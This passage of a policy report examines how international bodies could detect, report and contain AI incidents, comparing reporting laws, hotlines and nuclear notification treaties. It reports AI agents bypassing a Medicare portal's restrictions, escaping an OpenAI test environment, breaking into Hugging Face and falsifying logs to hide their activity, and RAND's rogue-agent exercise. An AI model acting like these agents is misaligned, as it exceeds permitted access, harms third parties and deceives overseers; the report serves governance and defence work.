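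Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten incidents, which they chose partly to probe difficult areas and which could not represent every type of AI risk. They designed the criteria and classified the incidents themselves. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently, and recommend exercises with outside participants. No independent panel had decided beforehand which incidents warranted an international response, so the test could show where the criteria are hard to apply but not how often they lead to the right classification.

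### Four faults in the reporting rules

An international body can assess only the incidents that someone reports to it, and the developer sees the danger first in most types of AI incident. Gomez and colleagues compared their criteria with the EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026. They identified four faults that would leave serious incidents unreported.

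Both laws mostly require reports only after harm is confirmed. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under SB 53, the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that discovers a theft may therefore have nothing to report until someone is hurt, and it may never learn of the injury. SB 53 does not require injury when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

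Another fault is to assess every incident separately, which misses harm that accumulates across many small incidents. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys property worth more than $1 billion. In the Grok case, thousands of users acting independently made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour at the peak, including images of minors. Gomez and colleagues rated each image at level 2 or 3 on the harm scale, which is too low to escalate, but regulators in twelve jurisdictions opened investigations.

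The paper gives two inconsistent accounts of how the images escalated once they were counted together. In one, the total reaches level 4 or 5, while in the other, no category of harm reaches level 4 and the case escalates only because it crossed borders. The second account is more worrying because it implies that the scale fails for this kind of harm even after the images are added up. The scale also made no adjustment for some victims being children.

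The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires banks and other financial firms to add up related technical failures over a rolling six-month window and assess the total. An AI company could do the same for its own model, but only someone with data from several companies could spot a pattern across them.

Some thresholds are also too legalistic to apply quickly. Lawyers could need weeks to decide whether an incident breaches EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. DORA gives firms measurable tests. An incident affecting a critical service can qualify as major based on whether it affects more than 10 percent of users or more than 100,000 clients, lasts over 24 hours, affects at least two EU countries, or costs more than €100,000. Precise numbers can also mislead, because harm to rights or dignity is harder to measure than financial loss. Gomez and colleagues accept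 this, but still want measurable substitutes for the legal categories to be prepared before an incident.

The fourth fault is that the rules are written for events with a beginning and an end. OpenAI reported that about 0.07 percent of its weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of conditions such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. This incident had no start date. A globally available chatbot would always meet the criterion on spread, so the alarm would either never stop or lose its meaning. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, propose setting an acceptable baseline and escalating when the rate rises above it by an agreed amount. Somebody would have to decide how much psychological harm is acceptable, a decision companies currently make for themselves.

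Once an incident qualifies, developers have little time to report it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. California's SB 53 allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents. Developers send these reports to their regulator in Brussels, California or New York, so if the harm occurs in another country, such as Australia, someone still has to notify that country's government.

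### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (US time), OpenAI was evaluating an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, by having it research public spending on medicines. When the agent could not get some of the data it requested, it bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened non-public files. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), these were aggregated health statistics and internal files, and the Australian government believes the agent did not access personal data.

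OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past activity. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a mailbox for tip-offs about security flaws. This was 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, according to documents tabled in parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The documents also show that the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

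News of the breach took about 93 days to reach the head of government. OpenAI did not notice the breach for 54 days and waited 30 more before reporting it, and the Australian government then took nine days to pass the report on. A reporting deadline would have shortened only the 30-day wait, unless it also pushed companies to look harder for breaches.

Gomez and colleagues published their framework before this case became public, so they did not classify it. An AI agent clearly caused the incident, and the portal was civilian. The incident involved no help with weapons and no theft of model weights. The remaining immediate trigger would apply if the developer lacked a "confirmed ability to intervene, correct, or shut down" the system.

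On a narrow reading, OpenAI did not lose control of the agent. The agent evaded the portal's restrictions, not OpenAI's, and there is no public evidence that it would have resisted being switched off. On a wide reading, OpenAI did lose control, because it did not know about the incident for 54 days and so could not intervene. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary committee that the company now watches models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet. This suggests that its ability to intervene in June was mostly theoretical. If that counts as loss of control, OpenAI should have escalated the incident by 11 August.

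Gomez and colleagues seem to favour the narrow reading. They issued only an alert about the coding agent that attacked a maintainer, even though nobody had identified the operator or the model, so nobody could confirm that a developer was able to stop it. The usual definition of loss of control, in which regaining control is very costly or impossible, also supports the narrow reading.

On the narrow reading, the assessor next asks whether the breach is part of a pattern. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, which is recent enough to count if the two incidents had a similar cause. Grouping them would raise the total harm, but the framework has no formula for adding a copied statistics file to an attack on a company. Taken alone, the Medicare breach falls far short of level 4. The criterion on spread doesn't apply either, because the confirmed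 harm was in one country and had apparently stopped. That criterion covers where harm occurs but not who knows about it, which is an important gap here because the harm was in Australia and the only people who knew of it were at an American company.

The copying cannot be undone, but it is hard to name a consequence for a third country. The remaining question is whether the incident was a near miss. If the agent could as easily have entered a database of patient records, the averted harm was severe and other developers' agents might do the same, so the result is an alert. If the portal was open to attack because it held nothing sensitive, no severe harm was averted and the assessor discards the case. The same facts can therefore lead to any of the three outcomes.

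The WHO's four questions, adapted to AI, give a firmer answer. The impact was not serious, and trade restrictions were unlikely. But the event was unusual, since researchers called it the first autonomous hack of a government website, and it could plausibly have recurred elsewhere. Two answers are yes, so OpenAI or its government would have had to notify. Gomez and colleagues rejected novelty as a criterion because it does not justify escalation by itself. Novelty is not enough by itself under the WHO's rules either, but it counts as one of the two yes answers needed. The rules determine only whether to notify, which is a much smaller step than starting an international response.

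In November 2026, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted the recommendations of a government review, including mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. The official statement does not define a model that is out of control, according to Infobae. Companies had previously decided for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a reporting law.

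### False alarms and late ones

How readily to escalate depends on which mistake costs more. Suppose a false alarm costs F, and escalating a real emergency promptly prevents harm worth L. If p is the probability that the emergency is real, escalation is worthwhile on average when pL is greater than (1 − p)F, or

p > F / (F + L).

If L is 99 times F, the threshold is 1 percent. Then 99 in 100 incidents that just pass the threshold will be false alarms, even though escalating was right each time.

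Governments would react badly to 99 false alarms. Mengesha warns that false alarms erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unseen. Each false alarm makes the next escalation a little harder to justify. If governments become so sceptical that prompt escalation prevents only half as much harm, L halves and the threshold rises to about 2 percent.

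Vague triggers can also undermine cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could jointly pay to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they did not know where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it and understood the stakes. He expects the same with AI. For example, a model might copy itself to outside computers but be unable to improve itself further, and everyone would be unsure how serious the situation was. An imperfect trigger that states have agreed on in advance may therefore work better than a more accurate one they have to debate during the event.

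An intermediate step before declaring an emergency reduces the harm from false alarms. The WHO's committee wanted one in January 2020, and Gomez and colleagues include one, which they call the alert. In the Medicare breach, a false alarm would have done very little harm, because a private call to the right office would have taken a few hours of a security team's time. Waiting left the flaw open for another month to anyone else who found it. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* quotes no one who thought the hack itself was a disaster, and Albanese called it minor.

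Even so, the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between someone finding a security flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours.

A company that reports an incident risks bad publicity and perhaps a penalty, while most of the benefit of an early warning goes to others. The Australian review recommended a time limit for reports, and according to HeadTopics, companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. The government has not yet said how long companies will have to report.

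## Warning other states

A company that reports an AI incident usually tells only one government. That government may then need to tell others, for two reasons. A protective warning lets other countries defend themselves. If an AI agent has escaped from a test and is breaking into hospitals through a flaw in common software, every country that uses the software needs to know about the flaw. A reassurance is meant to stop another government from mistaking the accident for an attack.

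A protective warning has to reach the people who run the threatened systems in every affected country. They can act on it even if they distrust the sender, because they can check their own software for the flaw. A reassurance goes mainly to a rival and concerns intentions, which the rival cannot inspect. According to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, the hotline that American and Chinese negotiators discussed in September 2026 could carry both kinds of message: warnings of rogue AI anywhere in the world, and notices that an autonomous system had done something that might look like an attack.

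### The argument from mistaken attribution

Attribution means working out who is responsible for an attack. The argument for a channel between rivals has four steps:

1. An autonomous AI system does damage in another country, although nobody ordered it to.
2. The victim cannot quickly tell where the attack came from, or whether anyone intended it.
3. The victim may retaliate before it finds out.
4. An early and believable message from the country of origin makes retaliation less likely.

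The first step has already happened, though not between rival states. The Medicare breach involved two allies, the United States and Australia, and in July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a private company.

The attack on Hugging Face also supports the second step. The agents tried to hide what they were doing by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. However, the argument is stronger when it rests on doubt about intent than on doubt about origin, because a victim with no idea who attacked it has nobody to retaliate against. It is more dangerous if China, for example, traces an intrusion to an American company's computers and cannot tell whether the American government ordered it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote about this problem in an article cited in The Straits Times'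 *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, saying it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

The third step is the weakest, at least in peacetime. Governments constantly break into one another's networks, and the victims seldom respond with force. When the United States blamed Russian intelligence for the SolarWinds hack, which had reached several federal agencies, it imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats. Even a stray missile does not always lead to fighting. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan, and took two days to acknowledge it. Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately, but did not fire back.

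Retaliation becomes more plausible if two countries are already close to war, or if the AI system disrupts something a government would need to fight one. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Tom's Hardware describes a faster danger, in which one country's autonomous weapon responds to a provocation and triggers the other country's system before people can intervene. A hotline would be of little use then, because people could not read the messages fast enough.

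The last step depends on whether the victim believes the message. A government that had attacked on purpose would also like its victim to think it was an accident. Suppose the victim at first considers an accident and an attack equally likely, and expects a message after 90 percent of accidents. If attackers would send the same message 90 percent of the time, it tells the victim nothing. If they would send it only 30 percent of the time, the message raises the probability of an accident from 50 to 75 percent, because

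0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.

If attackers would send it only 5 percent of the time, the probability rises to about 95 percent.

A warning is more believable if sending it would undermine an attack. An attacker would rarely announce an intrusion that the victim had not yet noticed. It would also be reluctant to hand over the stolen passwords and network addresses the system was using, since the victim could then shut the system out. A rival also has more reason to believe a government that visibly stops the system or has reported its own minor accidents for years.

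A working channel also makes silence more suspicious. In the 30 percent example, if no message arrives, the probability of an accident falls from 50 to 12.5 percent. But the other government may be silent because it does not know what happened. OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach for weeks, and a suspicious victim expecting a prompt message could have taken the delay as evidence of guilt. Governments that set up a channel would therefore need to be frank about how much they can detect.

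### Hotlines and notification treaties

States have built several warning arrangements since the 1960s. They differ in who has to speak first.

| Arrangement | Who tells whom | What they report | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | One leader tells the other | Anything urgent, at the sender's choice | No deadline |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | The US and Soviet navies tell each other | Ships' manoeuvres, dangerous exercises, collisions | Signals on the spot; usually three to five days' notice of dangerous activities |
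| Early Notification Convention, 1986 | The state responsible for a nuclear accident tells affected states and the IAEA | What happened, when and where, then data on the release | "Forthwith" |
| US–Russia cyber link, 2013 | Each government asks or warns the other | Cyber incidents and exercises | Staffed around the clock, with no deadline |
| US–China cyber hotline, 2015 | Each government complains to the other | Problems with requests for help against hackers | No deadline |

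During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following year. People called it the "red telephone", but it used no telephones, according to SecurityWeek's *Russia and US Setup Cybersecurity Hotline Prevent Accidental Cyberwar*. It carried written text, which is easier to translate exactly.

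President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to reassure Moscow in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Johnson told Moscow that the aircraft were going only to investigate, so Soviet commanders did not have to guess why American warplanes were approaching a war zone. They might have held back even without the message.

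American and Soviet ships and aircraft also harassed each other at sea throughout the 1960s. Under the 1972 agreement, their commanders promised to keep clear of each other's formations and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to review incidents. John Lehman, who ran the US Navy for most of the 1980s, said incidents had become far less common than before the agreement. But they did not stop, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The agreement combined limits on behaviour, which are regulatory, with signals and meetings, which are operational, so its record does not show how well warnings work alone.

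The closest model for a duty to warn is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states adopted within five months of the accident at the Chernobyl nuclear plant on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told nobody abroad about the accident until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation that day.

The Convention applies when an accident has released, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety. The state responsible for the facility must notify the IAEA and, either directly or through the agency, the states that may be affected. It must then supply the information it has on the cause, the size and composition of the release, the weather and the protective measures it has taken. Each member names a contact point that must be available at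 all times. Notification is voluntary for other nuclear accidents, including those involving nuclear weapons.

The Convention requires states to give notice "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to do so, and the state that had the accident judges first whether it matters abroad. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur in nature. Calculations based on the weather suggested that it came from the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility and no state notified the others of an accident. The levels in Europe were harmless, so a government could have argued that it had no duty to report. An AI treaty would have a similar weakness if a developer's home government alone decided which incidents were serious enough to report.

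Governments later adapted these arrangements to cyberattacks. In 2013 the United States and Russia began to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a link dating from 1987, for cyber incidents. The aim, according to the official text archived by the American Presidency Project, was to reduce "the possibility of misperception and escalation". Security Magazine reports that the two countries would also warn each other of cyber exercises that might look like attacks. The 2015 agreement between the United States and China was narrower. According to the White House wording reproduced in emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015), officials would use a hotline to escalate problems that arose while answering requests for help. The first meeting under the agreement was due by the end of 2015, followed by two a year. The talks continued in a new format in 2017 and then lapsed.

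Both cyber channels were mainly for a government to question the other about something it suspected. Waiting for such a question would be too late for many AI incidents, because the victim may not have noticed anything. An AI channel needs the country of origin to make contact first, as the Convention requires, and to admit that a system under its jurisdiction has done harm.

### When messages fail

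In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. It had told Russia in advance, but the notice did not reach the crews who operated Russia's early-warning radar. The crews thought the rocket might be a nuclear missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the alarm passed. Similarly, OpenAI's email about Medicare failed because it sat in a general mailbox.

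Sometimes the other state does not answer. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's Asia coordinator, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had used their hotlines to China, the calls had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart the same day, and according to the Pentagon, China declined. China's defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. A government that treats contact as a reward for good behaviour will tend to withdraw it in a crisis, when it is most needed.

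The balloon is also an example of a failed reassurance. The Chinese government said it was a civilian research airship blown off course, but the American government called it a spy balloon. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, later said the wind had probably carried it off course, so part of the explanation may have been true. However, China gave this explanation only after the Americans had made the balloon public, and offered them little they could check.

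### The US–China channel of 2026

The American and Chinese governments announced an AI incident channel at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. The official American text is a White House fact sheet of 25 September, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the relevant lines. According to the fact sheet, the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet "by November 2026", and had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

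China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese text a day later in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Its content is almost the same, but it uses "AI" wherever the White House wrote "SI". According to Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods*, the White House claimed that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" for "applicable technologies". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The difference would matter if one side thought the channel covered only the most advanced systems.

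China's Ministry of Commerce added, in a statement carried by Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, that the dialogue would be led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also lead their countries' trade talks. It said they had already held the first session. Neither announcement names anyone to send or receive an alert. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, but the Chinese text does not explain which channel would handle a military AI accident.

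Neither government defined an incident. The experts VOA interviewed disagreed about the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Only Triolo's threshold would cover a breach like the one at Medicare.

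The announcements also leave out companies' duties. Triolo said both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. Under the California and New York laws, companies report to state authorities, but federal officials would contact Beijing.

Bessent gave his fullest account of the plan in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that the governments expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes he gave no starting date and did not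 explain how officials would handle alerts.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November and pledged to cooperate more on it, according to the Chinese account in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The next day Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this.

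The two countries' leaders therefore exchanged views on AI in November. It is less certain that the dialogue itself met, because these reports describe the leaders' meeting and not a separate session led by Bessent and He. They also do not report that the incident channel had opened.

Some doubt that much more will follow. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, since China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". But a hotline does not require such a treaty, and McGuire himself thought dialogue could build confidence. LaRoche called the hotline a step in the right direction. Triolo thought a channel could remain useful when relations were tense, as long as it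 protected sensitive information. *Before the first AI crisis*, by three analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, calls for Washington and Beijing to develop "a habit of talking" (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

Past calls that went unanswered raise the more serious doubt about the channel. Regular meetings and a staffed office at each end would help and would cost little. The channel cannot reliably carry a warning or a reassurance until the governments agree on those arrangements and make companies report to them. It would also leave out every other country that might need protection.

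### Why governments hide incidents

A government with a working channel may still decide to say nothing. A report could reveal the existence of a secret model, a weakness in a company's security, or how an intelligence agency discovered the problem. Anyone seeking compensation could use it as evidence. It is also embarrassing to admit losing control of a technology in which the country claims to lead.

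Against these costs, a government has to weigh the risk of exposure. Suppose reporting an incident costs it R, while concealment costs H if others find out, and the chance that they will is q. Reporting is the better choice for the government when qH is greater than R, or

q > R / H.

Suppose a government loses 10 units if it reports an incident and 40 if it hides the incident and is exposed. It does better by hiding the incident unless the chance of exposure is above 25 percent. Halving the loss from reporting lowers that threshold to 12.5 percent.

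An accident is harder to hide when others can detect it independently. The Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl accident within hours of Swedish instruments detecting its fallout, and the WHO can follow up unofficial reports of disease. For AI, the evidence would have to come from victims' logs, cloud computing companies and outside testers. It would also have to identify the source, because detection alone may not lead anyone to admit responsibility. European stations detected ruthenium-106 in 2017, but no one admitted releasing it.

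Other designs reduce how much a report has to disclose. A standard form could cover what the system did, which flaws it used and whether it has stopped, but not how the model works. For a research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts. Their paper, *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, found that incident reporting is one of the most feasible forms of near-term cooperation, partly because it does not require sharing sensitive details. The experts also rated companies lowest of all the groups involved in AI governance, mainly because of their profit motive and lack of transparency and accountability, which is a reason not to leave reporting to their discretion.

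Aviation offers a way to reduce the fear of punishment. American pilots can report mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. Governments could similarly agree that notifying another state is not an admission of legal responsibility. The protection would need limits, or a careless developer could escape the consequences of repeated accidents by reporting each one.

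Confidentiality makes governments more willing to report incidents but can leave other countries exposed. A secret message from Washington to Beijing might prevent a confrontation while hospitals in Brazil remained vulnerable to the same rogue agent. Officials could avoid much of this risk by splitting the message. They would publish the software flaw and the signs of an intrusion without naming the source, and send the account of what went wrong only to the government that might otherwise suspect an attack.

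## Containing an incident and helping those affected

After a warning, responders still have to stop the dangerous AI system and repair the damage it has done. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that researchers have done extensive work on preventing loss of control but very little on what to do once it has happened. The response to an incident has five stages, which often overlap.

| Stage | What responders have to do | Who holds the means | What an international body could add |
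|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Find out what the system is doing and who runs it | The victim has records of the damage, and the developer has records of the model's activity | Ask developers in several countries to check their records |
| Containment | Stop the system and close the routes it uses | Developers, cloud providers and network operators, whom governments can order to act | Pass on requests so that companies in different countries act together |
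| Assistance | Bring in people and equipment | Governments and companies that employ specialists | Match requests with offers, on terms agreed beforehand |
| Recovery | Restore damaged services | The owners of those services | Money and shared equipment for poorer states |
| Review | Find the causes and prevent a repeat | The developer, which has most of the evidence | Investigators whom the developer did not choose |

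Companies hold most of the means to respond to an AI incident. A government can give orders only to companies in its jurisdiction, and an international body can give orders only if states let it. Such a body is therefore mainly useful for connecting people who each have part of what a response needs.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a well-documented test of these stages. OpenAI was measuring how well its GPT-5.6 Sol model and a more capable research model, which it did not plan to release, could exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Agents running on these models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test.

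The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service and shuts it down; cyber tests resume two days later |
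| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose AI carried it out |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to the attack, tells Hugging Face and starts to contain the agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

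Hugging Face diagnosed its side of the attack in hours, using AI to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events. It said this work would usually take days. The commercial models it tried at first refused to help, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, which it could run on its own computers.

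These records showed what the agents had done but not who was running them. OpenAI learned who was running them almost by accident. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

Hugging Face and OpenAI both acted to contain the attack. Hugging Face closed the flaws, removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. It did this before OpenAI got in touch, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). But Hugging Face could not switch off agents running on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI did nothing to contain the attack until a week after the break-in ended.

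Hugging Face said it had hired outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, but did not mention any international body. OpenAI later brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Governments may have spoken to one another privately, but the companies did the publicly known work.

An international body could hardly have contained the attack faster than Hugging Face did, but it could have helped identify the attacker. It was public knowledge from 16 July that an unidentified AI system had attacked the company. If a contact point had asked the main developers that day to check their records, OpenAI might have found its agents up to four days sooner. An American agency could have asked American companies, but an international contact point would be more useful when the developer could just as easily be in China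 or Europe. It could also keep a list of verified incident responders, so that commercial developers knew whom to exempt from their usual refusals.

The review depended heavily on OpenAI. OpenAI published its own 37-page account, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis on the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only 7 to 13 July. That excluded the decision of 27 June to let the test continue, and the week it took OpenAI to find out what its agents had done. OpenAI did describe the earlier events in its own report, and conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

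Aviation has a better arrangement. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries of the airline and the manufacturer can take part. The manufacturer supplies evidence but does not decide which days the investigators examine.

The attack was an easy case in two respects. The agents were running in OpenAI's test environment, so OpenAI could stop them once it knew about them. Both companies are also headquartered in the United States and were willing to talk to each other.

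### RAND's work on loss of control

RAND, an American research organisation, has studied preparations for an emergency without those advantages, the loss of control over an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no agreement on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs to watch for. Detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little outside checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use.

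They also found that companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. OpenAI's on-call staff faced this problem a year later, when they had to decide whether an odd alert was a reason to stop a test. Firewalls and malware detection remain essential for containment, but Somani and colleagues warn that they may not be enough, particularly if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices. They advise developers to rehearse escalation procedures and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They advise governments to track computing resources, protect whistleblowers and coordinate better across borders.

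A separate RAND team rehearsed a much worse incident. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour exercise called "Robot Insurgency", held over two months from spring 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In the first half, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun taking over factories.

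The four runs had 50 participants in all. Seven were current or former senior US officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the last run consisted entirely of people with government experience.

What participants wanted to do depended on whom they blamed:

- If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
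- If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks.

Attribution dominated the discussion because RAND's scenario deliberately left the attacker unidentified. The more informative finding is that the possible responses were incompatible. A government cannot easily mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess in the first week could rule out the cooperation it needs in the second. Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

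The four groups had difficulty with containment. They wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but did not know which those were or whether the government could do it. Companies would have to help, including foreign ones, because many of the robots might be imported. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that officials would use to organise the response. For recovery, all four groups wanted backups for essential systems such as finance, food and health care. They also wanted to set up a channel to China, before any crisis, for discussing rogue AI.

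Smith and colleagues recorded what participants in the exercise wished they had, but did not test whether it would work. Nobody played China, an AI company or an international organisation. The exercise therefore suggests that American officials would look for foreign help in such a crisis, but it cannot show whether they would get any.

### Asking for help

The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, adopted in 1986 alongside the Early Notification Convention, gives states a standard procedure for requesting help. A member that needs help can ask any other member directly or through the IAEA, even if the accident began in another country. It says what kind of help it needs and gives the helpers the information they require. A state that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse.

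The Convention settles in advance several matters that would otherwise take time to negotiate. Members tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could send. The state that asked for help directs the operation on its territory. Helpers have legal protection while they work and must keep confidential information secret. Assisting states can offer help for free or ask for repayment, and are supposed to consider the needs of developing countries when deciding.

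The IAEA's work in Georgia is an example of such help. In December 2001, three men found two hot metal objects in a forest and used them to keep warm. The objects were abandoned radioactive sources from Soviet generators. At Georgia's request, the IAEA sent experts to help recover the sources. Hospitals in France and Russia treated two of the men.

Most of this procedure would carry over to AI. A country whose hospitals were under attack by an AI agent could ask one office for help instead of calling a dozen governments. It would know in advance who was in charge and who would pay. But the Convention binds states, and the people who understand a particular AI model mostly work for the company that built it. An AI version would need companies to put their own specialists on the list, or governments to have the power to send them.

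Trust would also be harder to establish. A team searching for an intruder may need access to the networks of hospitals, banks or ministries, whereas a team measuring radiation learns little about a country's secrets. Many governments would hesitate to give such access to experts from a country that also spies on them. They would find it easier to ask for help if they could choose who provided it, or if local staff could run the tools themselves. Hugging Face gained a similar advantage by using a model on its own computers, because it didn't have to send records containing stolen credentials outside the company.

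Chatham House recommends building crisis preparation into the technical aid that poorer states already receive, and setting up regional crisis centres and shared forensic facilities. A list of foreign experts is of little use to a country with nobody who can preserve evidence or carry out the experts' advice.

### Rapid-response teams

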